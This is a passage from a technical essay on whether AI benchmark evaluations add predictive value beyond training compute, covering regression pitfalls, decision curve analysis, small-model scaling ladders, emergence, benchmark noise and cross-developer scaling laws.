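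Larger samples make this worse. With a reliability of 0.4 and fairly weak correlations of 0.3, Westfall and Yarkoni put the false-positive rate at 48% for a sample of 3,000, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. It reached 76% for a sample of 30,000, even with correlations of only 0.2. More data gives stronger evidence of an association that really exists, but doesn't prevent the regression from attributing it to the wrong variable. AI researchers have far fewer models to study, but the correlations among compute, benchmarks and outcomes can be much stronger, so the same error can occur with a few dozen models.

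Sechrest pointed out that a measure can show incremental validity just by being more reliable than the others. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants a better forecast can still benefit from the benchmark, but should ask whether a more accurate compute figure would improve the forecast as much for less money. The developer shouldn't conclude that the benchmark measures an ability that scale doesn't capture.

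Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each quantity as a hidden variable behind several measurements and estimate the error in each measurement. They compared these models with ordinary regression, using data from 604 people on two personality questionnaires that were supposed to share three traits. With regression, they repeatedly found that each questionnaire's version of a shared trait predicted behaviour independently of the other version. With structural equation models, they almost never found this.

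If there is only one measurement of the baseline, they suggest trying a range of assumed reliabilities. For a single baseline predictor, the new score's separate contribution vanishes when the baseline's reliability is

r_base × r_both / r_new

For Benchmark A, this reliability is 0.72/0.75 = 0.96, so a small amount of error in the index would explain A's whole contribution. For Benchmark B, it is 0.24/0.50 = 0.48. An index with a reliability of 0.48 couldn't correlate above √0.48 = 0.69 with any outcome. The actual index correlates 0.80 with the outcome, so error in the index can't account for all of B's gain.

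### Too few models, too much alike

A developer with only ten past models will get poor results from these equations. With one baseline predictor, adding a column of random numbers would explain, on average, one-eighth of the variance the baseline left unexplained. If the baseline's R² is 0.64, the random numbers would add about 0.045, nine times Benchmark A's true gain. A developer would need about 37 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting Benchmark B's contribution, and nearly 600 for the same chance of detecting A's.

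Few collections contain that many independent models. A company may release the same design in five sizes, all trained on similar data. Suppose 30 models come from six families of five, and forecast errors within a family correlate 0.6. The sample then contains about as much information as nine unrelated models (30/(1 + 4 × 0.6)). A benchmark might also appear useful because its scores indicate which developer made a model, and that developer's models do well on the outcome for some other reason.

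The spread of models in the sample also matters. Suppose the index correlates 0.80 with the outcome over all models, but the developer cares only about frontier models, whose index scores are a third as spread out. If the underlying relationship is the same among frontier models, the correlation drops to 0.41 and R² to 0.16, although the index's forecast errors are as large as before. Benchmark B would add 0.17 to R² in this narrower group, slightly more than the index contributes. So a study of all models and a study of frontier models can reach opposite conclusions about the same benchmark, even if both are done correctly.

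Measurement error also matters more at the frontier, where compute varies less between models. If compute figures are typically wrong by 30%, the margin that the European Commission allows, their reliability is about 0.99 in a sample where compute typically varies by a factor of ten, but only about 0.76 where it typically varies by a factor of 1.6.

A wide range of release dates, by contrast, inflates correlations. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models of the same age, but both rise over the years. If release date accounts for 80% of the variance in each, the scores will correlate at 0.8 in the pooled sample. A shared trend can also make a benchmark look like a good predictor of any outcome that has been rising. Including release date in the baseline removes most of this inflation if the fitted trend has the right shape.

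Missing compute figures are harder to deal with. If developers keep figures private for their most capable models, dropping those models leaves a sample that may not represent the frontier. Filling the gaps with outside estimates adds error, which makes any benchmark look more useful than it is. If the estimates rely on benchmark scores, the benchmarks will look redundant with compute because the compute figures were derived from them.

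The outcome can be contaminated in a similar way. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of teachers who rate pupils' intelligence after seeing their intelligence test scores. Experts who rate a model's usefulness after reading its benchmark results would produce the same false agreement between ratings and scores.

### Testing on models the equation has not seen

An analyst can guard against family effects by fitting both equations to all families but one, making forecasts for the omitted family, and repeating this for each family. If the new benchmark improves forecasts only for families already in the sample, it will do little to improve forecasts for a new developer's model.

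An out-of-time test is closer to the forecast a developer has to make. The analyst fits both equations to models released before some date, forecasts the outcome for later models, then moves the date forward and repeats. This can show that a benchmark no longer predicts the outcome, perhaps because developers began training for it.

The test must use only inputs that were available at the cutoff date. Epoch AI's index values shift as new results enter the fit, so an index downloaded today already contains information about the later models being predicted. Any one cutoff date also leaves few later models to test on, so a good result from a single split may be luck.

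### A worked case: translated benchmarks

Evaluators often test models in smaller languages with a machine translation of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice test of knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used nested regression to examine whether scores on the translated test predict results on tests originally written in those languages.

One study tested 29 models from 17 families, with between 360 million and 123 billion parameters, on seven pairs of tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Each pair had a native test and a translated one. The two tests mostly ranked the models similarly, with agreement between 0.72 and 0.89 for six pairs and 0.51 for the seventh, on a scale where 1 means identical order. But strong models do well on most tests, so similar rankings could just reflect general strength.

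The baseline therefore had two predictors, the logarithm of the model's parameter count and its score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language. The longer equation added the translated MMLU score. Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust if it passed three checks. The improvement had to be statistically significant, the 95% interval for the new score's coefficient had to exclude zero, and the coefficient had to stay positive and significant whichever of the 17 families they left out. A marginal result was significant on the full sample but failed another check. The main results were:

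| Native test | R², baseline | R² with translated MMLU | Gain (95% interval) | Partial correlation | Family omissions survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov: Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 (0.038 to 0.253) | 0.94 | 17 of 17 | robust |
| INCLUDE: Lithuanian exam questions | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 (0.021 to 0.148) | 0.83 | 17 of 17 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz: Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 (0.009 to 0.087) | 0.79 | 17 of 17 | robust |
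| Exam-ET: Estonian school exams | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 (0.010 to 0.044) | 0.73 | 17 of 17 | robust |
| INCLUDE: Estonian exam questions | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 (0.000 to 0.199) | 0.57 | 16 of 17 | marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 (0.000 to 0.027) | 0.43 | 14 of 17 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts: questions about Sweden | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 (0.000 to 0.163) | 0.23 | 0 of 17 | null |

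The translated test adds less to R² for the Estonian school exams than for SwedishFacts, but only the Estonian gain is robust. Model size and Belebele scores already explained 95% of the variation in the Estonian exam scores, and the translated test explained about half of the rest. For SwedishFacts, size and Belebele left much more variation unexplained, and the translated test explained about 5% of it. With 29 models and two baseline predictors, a predictor made of random numbers would add about 0.025 to R² for SwedishFacts, so the observed gain of 0.035 is barely more than chance would produce.

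Thellmann and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to shared content. Most of the Swedish exam material covers subjects also found in MMLU, such as medicine and science, while SwedishFacts asks about Swedish people and events. A need for local knowledge doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the Norwegian quiz had a robust result even though about 86% of its questions were culturally sensitive. An exploratory analysis split the questions by cultural content. The gain for the Swedish exams was 0.140 on neutral questions and 0.060 on culturally sensitive ones, while the gain for SwedishFacts was not significant on either kind.

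The answer format may also have affected the results. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests with free-form answers, so the study can't separate the effect of its content from that of its format. Some of the gain on the other tests could come from skill at multiple-choice questions. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the Danish tests are also multiple-choice and showed only a small, fragile gain.

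The measurement-error problem also applies here, because parameter count and a reading test both measure general strength imperfectly. As a check, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score to the baseline. The gain from the translated score rose for five pairings and fell for two, and it remained significant for all but SwedishFacts. General familiarity with MMLU's content therefore doesn't explain the results, but the English score is also imprecise, and Thellmann and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a purely language-specific effect.

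This is good evidence that one test can add information beyond model size and another test, but it doesn't show that testing adds information beyond training compute, which was not in the baseline. The researchers measured size by total parameters, although some models use only a fraction of them on each token. Llama 4 Scout, for example, has 109 billion and uses 17 billion. The researchers also predicted results on another benchmark, not harm or usefulness. They checked whether the coefficient held up each time they left out a model family, but they did not forecast results for the omitted families or use earlier models to predict later ones.

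### From prediction to decisions

A reliable gain in prediction may not change any decisions. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to connect prediction to decisions in medicine. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that was more informative about practical value than the usual accuracy statistics and less cumbersome than a full decision analysis.

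The method starts from a threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would intervene. Like the 1/11 in the release example, this threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Each way of making the decision then gets a net benefit, which *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* defines as

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

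where n is the number of cases and p is the threshold probability. Take 100 models of which 20 are dangerous, and the test that flags 18 of those along with 16 safe ones. Its net benefit is 0.18 − 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.164. Withholding every model has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.12, and releasing every model has zero. The test's advantage over the better of these is 0.044. Multiplied by the loss of 100 from a dangerous release, that is 4.4, exactly the value of information calculated earlier for this test.

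A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that decision-makers might reasonably hold. To judge a new evaluation, an analyst compares the curve for the baseline with the curve for the baseline plus the new score. Here is the comparison for Benchmarks A and B, assuming that scores follow bell curves and that the fifth of models with the worst outcomes are the dangerous ones:

| Threshold for withholding | Release all | Withhold all | Index alone | Index and A | Index and B |
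|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/101 (about 1%) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 1/11 (about 9%) | 0 | 0.120 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.600 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

At the 9% threshold, a developer using the index alone withholds about 29 safe models in every 100. Adding B cuts this to 25 and catches slightly more of the dangerous ones. In the units of the release example, B saves 0.57 per model and A saves 0.04, so the developer should pay for B only if it costs less than 0.57 per model. At the 1% threshold, even B adds little, because a developer that cautious withholds most models anyway.

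Decision curves also penalise forecasts whose probabilities are wrong. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistical tests, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One was better at ranking men by risk, placing a man with cancer above a man without it 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the other. But its probabilities were somewhat off, so a doctor couldn't choose between the models from the ranking figures alone. An AI benchmark could likewise rank models well by danger but lead a developer to underestimate how dangerous they all are.

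The formula is hard to fill in for frontier AI because few models have caused severe harm, and a developer may never learn whether a model it withheld was dangerous. A doctor, by contrast, eventually learns from the biopsy who had cancer. Analysts can use a nearer outcome, such as success in a realistic trial with human users, but the curve then shows the net benefit of predicting the trial's result rather than of predicting severe harm.

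### A protocol for a new evaluation

1. Write down the decision, the target outcome and the threshold probability before looking at any scores. Choose an outcome that nobody derived from the new evaluation, and have its raters work without seeing the results.

2. Fix the baseline. It should include log compute, model size, release date and an existing index, with index values as they stood at the time of each forecast. Mark which compute figures are estimates, and run the analysis with and without them.

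3. Count the model families as well as the models, and work out the smallest contribution the sample could detect. If that is larger than any plausible gain, treat the study as a pilot.

4. Fit the baseline equation and the extended equation to the same models. Report both R² values, the gain and the partial correlation. To get the uncertainty interval, resample whole families, because resampling single models would overstate how much independent evidence there is.

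5. Measure reliability by repeating the evaluation with different prompts and different halves of the questions, and get a second estimate of compute where possible. Then calculate how unreliable the baseline would have to be for the new score's contribution to vanish.

6. Repeat the analysis on frontier models alone.

7. Forecast each omitted family, then forecast later models from earlier ones. Report the gain in log score for both, including any losses.

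8. Convert the forecasts into probabilities of crossing the danger threshold, and check them against how often past models did cross it. Plot the net benefit of the baseline, the extended forecast, releasing every model and withholding every model.

9. Subtract the cost of running the evaluation, including the delay. If the extended forecast isn't ahead of the baseline at the decision-maker's own threshold after that, spend the money on another test or on a better measurement of the baseline.

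## Controlled experiments: the same recipe trained at several scales

Released models differ in data, training method and size, so it is hard to tell how much of a score compute could have predicted. In a controlled experiment, one team trains a series of models on the same data with the same method, varying only the size and the length of training, and checks how well results from the small models predict the scores of the large ones.

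Compute should predict scores best when only scale changes, as in these experiments. If a forecast is ten points off here, it is unlikely to do better for a company that has also changed its data. The errors in these experiments therefore give a rough lower bound on what testing a large model can add. The bound is rough because some of the error is random variation that no developer should act on, and a better forecasting method could remove some of the rest.

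### Ladders of small models

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 16 small models to forecast the scores of two large ones. One large model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The team trained each size four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

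The forecast has two steps. It starts by predicting a task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, per byte of text. For this the team fitted the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues separately for each benchmark. An S-shaped curve then converts the task loss into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k × (loss − L₀)))

The four constants a, b, k and L₀ also come from the small models. A model with a high loss does no better than guessing, and accuracy climbs towards a ceiling as the loss falls. The team had only 16 finished models to fit the loss formula, but could fit the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

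In the table below, the last column takes the ladder's forecast for the 13-billion model and corrects it by the error already seen on the 7-billion model. Bhagia and colleagues did not make this correction, but it follows from their figures. (The two ARC tests are school science questions and have nothing to do with ARC-AGI.)

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual | 13B forecast, corrected |
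|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest next event) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 50.1 |
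| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 85.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |

On four benchmarks, the ladder's forecasts were within about two points of the actual accuracy for both models. On ARC-Challenge, its forecast was more than ten points too low because errors in the two steps added up. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first step predicted a loss 7.0% too high. The second step, which converts loss to accuracy, would have put accuracy 7.6% too low even with the true loss. Together, the two errors made the accuracy forecast 16.9% too low.

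The correction reduces the average error for the 13-billion-parameter model from 4.2 points to 0.8. So this developer would have learned a good deal from testing the 7-billion model, but very little more from then testing the 13-billion model. However, the 13-billion model used only 2.4 times the compute of the 7-billion model, whereas the ladder had to predict results at 80 to 200 times the compute of its own largest model.

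These forecasts used parameters and tokens as separate inputs. When the team used only total compute, the error in the forecast MMLU loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13-billion-parameter model. On the two ARC benchmarks, however, forecasts of the loss from compute alone were more accurate.

### What later studies found

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the two-step method the traditional approach. By then, the method's record had become more mixed. Bhagia and colleagues had left two benchmarks out of their main results because the small models' scores did not rise steadily with scale, and other researchers found that such cases were common.

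In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted accuracy against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Accuracy improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or varied too much to tell whether there was one.

They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had formatted the questions differently, and one offered fewer answer options. A forecast from one experimental set-up may therefore fail in another that looks almost the same.

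To reach the 39% figure, Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-shaped curve, the shape the ladder method assumes. Their data also came from only two projects, so the figure is not a general rate of predictability. They allow that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

Researchers at Apple soon reported better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

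−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to forecast the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a separate comparison, their version of the two-step method had about three times the error of the direct formula.

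Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single-step formula and found it less reliable than two steps. The Apple team's error on ARC-Challenge was 0.7 points, while the ladder's was more than ten, but the studies used different formulas and the Apple team extrapolated over a much shorter range. I would not conclude that either method is better, since nobody has tested both over the same long range.

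*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network, rather than fitting a fixed formula, to predict later scores from earlier ones and from the losses on individual tokens. The network's error over 66 tasks was 44% lower than that of S-shaped curves fitted to average loss.

Poor experimental practice explains some of the earlier trouble with loss itself. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models as small as 4 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They could not fit a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings, and only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

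The same paper relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data reach about the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even when nobody could have forecast those capabilities. So under a fixed recipe, scale may largely determine a score even when nobody can predict it. Someone still has to test a model at the new scale to find out which capabilities go with that loss. After that, a second model with the same data and loss should need much less testing, which fits the corrected forecasts in the ladder table.

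### Sudden jumps

Forecasts are least accurate when a capability is absent in every small model and then appears in a larger one, which researchers call emergence or breakthrough scaling. The small models' results show no trend to extend, so a developer can't tell whether the jump will come in the next model or three models later.

Some jumps come from how a test counts success. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its success rate on each step improves steadily with scale.

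| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

A developer that had tested only the first three models would see almost no progress on the whole task. If it scored the steps separately, it would see steady progress and could forecast the remaining models' results. Bhagia and colleagues chose their answer format for a similar reason. Models that have to reply with the letter of the correct option show no ability until they have several billion parameters, but much smaller models show progress on the same questions when the evaluator compares the probabilities they assign to each answer.

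A smoother score makes the jump easier to predict, but the jump still matters. If an attack needs ten steps, the attacker cares about finishing all of them, and the chance of doing so rises from 3% to 35% as the success rate on each step rises from 70% to 90%.

Other jumps remain even when the scoring method changes. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) treats abilities that appear only past a task-specific threshold as a main obstacle to prediction. The Apple results do not remove this obstacle. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, and they say forecasts are reliable only past a level of compute that differs from task to task. Their formula can describe how scores rise once they have started rising, but a developer can't use it to predict when that will happen.

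Even a developer that has forecast a model's loss almost perfectly may not know whether the model is past the danger threshold, because its capabilities might have jumped. A test may therefore still be worth paying for.

### How accuracy loses its link to compute

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced one reason that performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict from scale. In five model families, they measured how closely the score on each question followed compute, and they repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw output into a final score.

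1. The model gives a log probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written next. On ARC-Challenge, this number had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions.

2. The evaluator converts the logarithm into an ordinary probability. This leaves the order of the models unchanged, so the rank correlation stays the same.

3. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 drops to about 40%.

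4. The evaluator marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability and wrong otherwise. The link with compute weakens again.

The damage begins at the third stage because that is where the wrong options enter the calculation. In an invented example, a question has four options and A is correct. Each model is larger than the one before it and gives A twice the raw probability that the previous model did.

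| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | A's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 50% | right |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 33% | wrong |
| Large | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 50% | right |

A scaling law for the probability of the correct answer would predict the first column perfectly but would not predict the medium model's mistake. That model's probability on B has grown faster than its probability on A, the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options generally rise together with compute, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

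They argue that these shifts don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the score if both remain less likely than the correct answer, but the model gets the question wrong if one becomes more likely. A forecaster who knows only the average probability on wrong options therefore can't tell how many questions the model will get wrong.

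This explains well why single questions are hard to predict, but I find it less convincing as a reason to give up on forecasting whole benchmarks. The ladder came within a point on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, and the Apple formula worked well on several of the benchmarks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Average accuracy can follow a smooth curve even when individual answers switch between right and wrong, provided forecasters fit the curve directly to accuracy instead of deriving it from the probability of the correct answer.

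### Signal and noise

A gap between a forecast and a benchmark score is worth investigating only if it is larger than the score's random variation. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured that variation for 30 benchmarks, using 465 models according to its main text or 375 according to its abstract.

The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores among models of similar compute, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. Suppose a group of models averages 40%, with the best at 44% and the worst at 36%. The signal is 8/40 = 0.20. If the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints is 0.4 points, the noise is 0.4/40 = 0.01 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

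They tested whether this ratio shows which benchmarks a developer can trust in small experiments. They used models of several sizes trained on each of 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' scores ranked the two in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models' scores. Signal alone and noise alone had little relation to how often the rankings matched, but the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in that rate between benchmarks.

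The 25 models at each size used similar compute but scored differently, and on a good benchmark the differences persisted in larger models. Compute could not have predicted these differences, so a cheap test of a small model added useful information, although it predicted only another benchmark score.

Noise also makes scaling forecasts less accurate. Heineman and colleagues forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model and compared the errors with how much the model's scores moved over its last 30 checkpoints. This noise accounted for 43% of the variation in error between tasks. They suggest treating noise as the lower limit on forecast error, since an error smaller than the noise is partly luck. For 1-billion-parameter models, ARC-Challenge scores ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints, so a developer learns almost nothing when a new model beats its forecast by one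 point on such a test.

The team tried three remedies:

- **Dropping noisy subjects.** MMLU consists of 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the best ratios raised agreement between small and large models by 2.6 percentage points. Half of the 20 subjects with many known labelling errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** Using the average of the last few checkpoints, instead of the final one, raised agreement on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. It reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 tasks.
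- **Scoring the probability of the correct answer.** This replaces right-or-wrong marks with the task loss that the ladder used. Agreement improved on 90% of benchmarks and forecast error fell on 73%. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and agreement from 68% to 95%. Forecast error did get worse on some tests, including SQuAD, a reading test, where it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

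The last remedy is more useful to a developer choosing training data than to one deciding whether to release a model. Users receive the program the model writes, and a model can assign the correct program a higher probability than before and still write one that fails. The wrong options that made the forecasts less accurate in Schaeffer's experiment may be noise to a data team, but customers will see those mistakes.

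### The same practice for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, controlled a different part of the recipe. Their 61 models came from six families with different training data, so some had seen far more material like the test questions than others. The researchers could not undo that, so they gave every model the same extra training on such material before the test.

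For each of 24 benchmarks, the researchers fine-tuned every model with five passes through the benchmark's own training questions. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and then scored it on the benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 before the practice to 0.76 after it, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks went from putting a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average agreement between NQ-Open, a question-answering test, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

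The researchers also arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and looked for a single underlying factor. The strongest factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before the practice and 86% after it. For the Qwen family alone, it explained 93%. At that level the table is nearly rank one, meaning that multiplying one number for the model by one number for the benchmark, then adding the benchmark's average, gives almost every score. The model's number rises with its training compute.

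One can take this as evidence that benchmarks ranked models differently mostly because the models had been prepared differently. A model that looked weak at maths and strong at medicine may have read fewer maths problems. If so, much of the information that a benchmark given without practice adds to compute reflects what the developer put in the training data, and a few weeks of fine-tuning could change the result. Someone choosing a model to adapt therefore has good reason to look at compute, or at loss on fresh text. For models without instruction tuning, loss before any practice predicted the rankings after practice with an average tau of 0.78.

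A hospital that plans to use a model without further training needs to know how well it performs now. Suppose model X scores 60% on a medical test and model Y scores 70%, but further training would raise X to 80% and Y to only 75%. The hospital should still pick Y unless it intends to do the training. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready to deploy.

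I think both readings are right, but for different decisions. For dangerous capabilities, the choice depends on what an attacker can do to the model. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable data can give the model the practice it lacks, so it is safer to measure potential. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and does not allow fine-tuning, the untreated score is closer to what a user can get, provided the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

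The choice of models and tests also contributed to the result. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes any general factor look large. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly in fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. After fine-tuning, 14% of the variation remained, which could be noise or include a specialised skill that matters for some decisions.

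### From small models to the frontier

The larger target model in the ladder study took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the developer in the opening example had used about fifty times as much. None of these experiments reaches that scale. The ladder study's ten-point errors on ARC-Challenge show how inaccurate a forecast can be when it extrapolates over a factor of one or two hundred in compute.

The recipes are also simpler than those behind commercial models. The ladder and the Apple formula forecast scores from pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and training on people's preferences can change benchmark accuracy and may require new terms in the formula. A compute forecast for a finished product would also have to cover those stages, so the lower bound from pretraining experiments probably understates the uncertainty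 a release team faces.

Most of the tests are multiple-choice or ask for a short answer, and the programming tests ask for single functions. None resembles METR's long software tasks, on which one early mistake can ruin the rest. The ten-step example suggests that scores on such tasks would jump suddenly more often, which would make them harder to forecast. But a large developer has many more past training runs to learn from than an academic team, which may help it forecast them. It could find out how predictable its own models are by taking models at several scales through every stage of training and testing each on long tasks.

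## Comparisons across developers: how far compute explains capability

When one team uses the same recipe for every model, compute predicts many test scores to within a few points. But companies differ in the data they collect, how they clean it and how they train their models after pretraining, so two models trained with the same compute can have quite different abilities. A regulator who has only compute figures needs to know how large these differences are.

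### One line for each family

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to compare recipes without training any models. They gathered benchmark scores for 77 base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. The models came from 21 families, such as the three sizes of LLaMA-2. They then used principal component analysis to replace the many scores with the few weighted averages that vary most from model to model.

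One of these averages, which covers all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues treat it as general capability. Within each family it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

Each family has its own θ, the return on extra compute, and its own ν, which sets the height of the line. The lines fit well, with an R² above 0.9, but most open families come in only three to five sizes, and almost any steady rise looks straight with so few points.

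Two invented model families show how models with equal compute can differ. Family A's capability is 0.8 × (log₁₀ compute − 23) and family B's is 1.2 × (log₁₀ compute − 24). The logistic function turns each capability into a benchmark score.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A's score | Family B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 50% | 23% |
| 10²⁴ | 69% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 83% | 77% |
| 10²⁶ | 92% | 92% |

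At 10²⁴ FLOP, developer A's model scores 19 points higher than developer B's, and B would need about 4.6 times as much compute to match it. A forecast based only on compute that predicted 60% for both models would be off by about ten points for each. Testing two models from each family would show how that family's scores rise with compute, and compute would then predict the scores of its other models well. A benchmark therefore adds the most information when a developer changes its training recipe, and much less when the developer only trains a larger model with the same recipe.

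### What a fixed amount of compute buys each year

Training methods also improve over time, and across the industry they improve as compute grows, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression. Ho and colleagues, who model capability as k × log(compute) + b, estimated the slope k from three generations of LLaMA models, with four models in each. Fitting k within a generation keeps the methods roughly constant.

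The average slope was 0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The gain from ten times the compute is a little over a third of the gap between them.

Once k is known, b is whatever capability the compute doesn't account for. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

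exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

In other words, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

That estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of the slope, k. The original LLaMA models had a slope of 0.18, which implies a fivefold yearly saving, compared with 0.20 for LLaMA 2 (fourfold) and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1 (twentyfold). If compute brings a smaller return, better methods must explain more of the progress, and a small change in k has a large effect because k is inside the exponential. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

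The developer in the opening example trained its model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Here is how much compute a competitor would need to match that model later:

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (bottom of the range) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²¹ |

At the central estimate of the rate of progress, a line fitted to last year's models underestimates the capability of this year's by 0.3 units, about three-quarters of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Adjusting for release date corrects this only if progress is steady. Ho and colleagues also assume that the compute saving is the same for small and large training runs, but they didn't have enough data to check this.

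### How much of the variation compute explains

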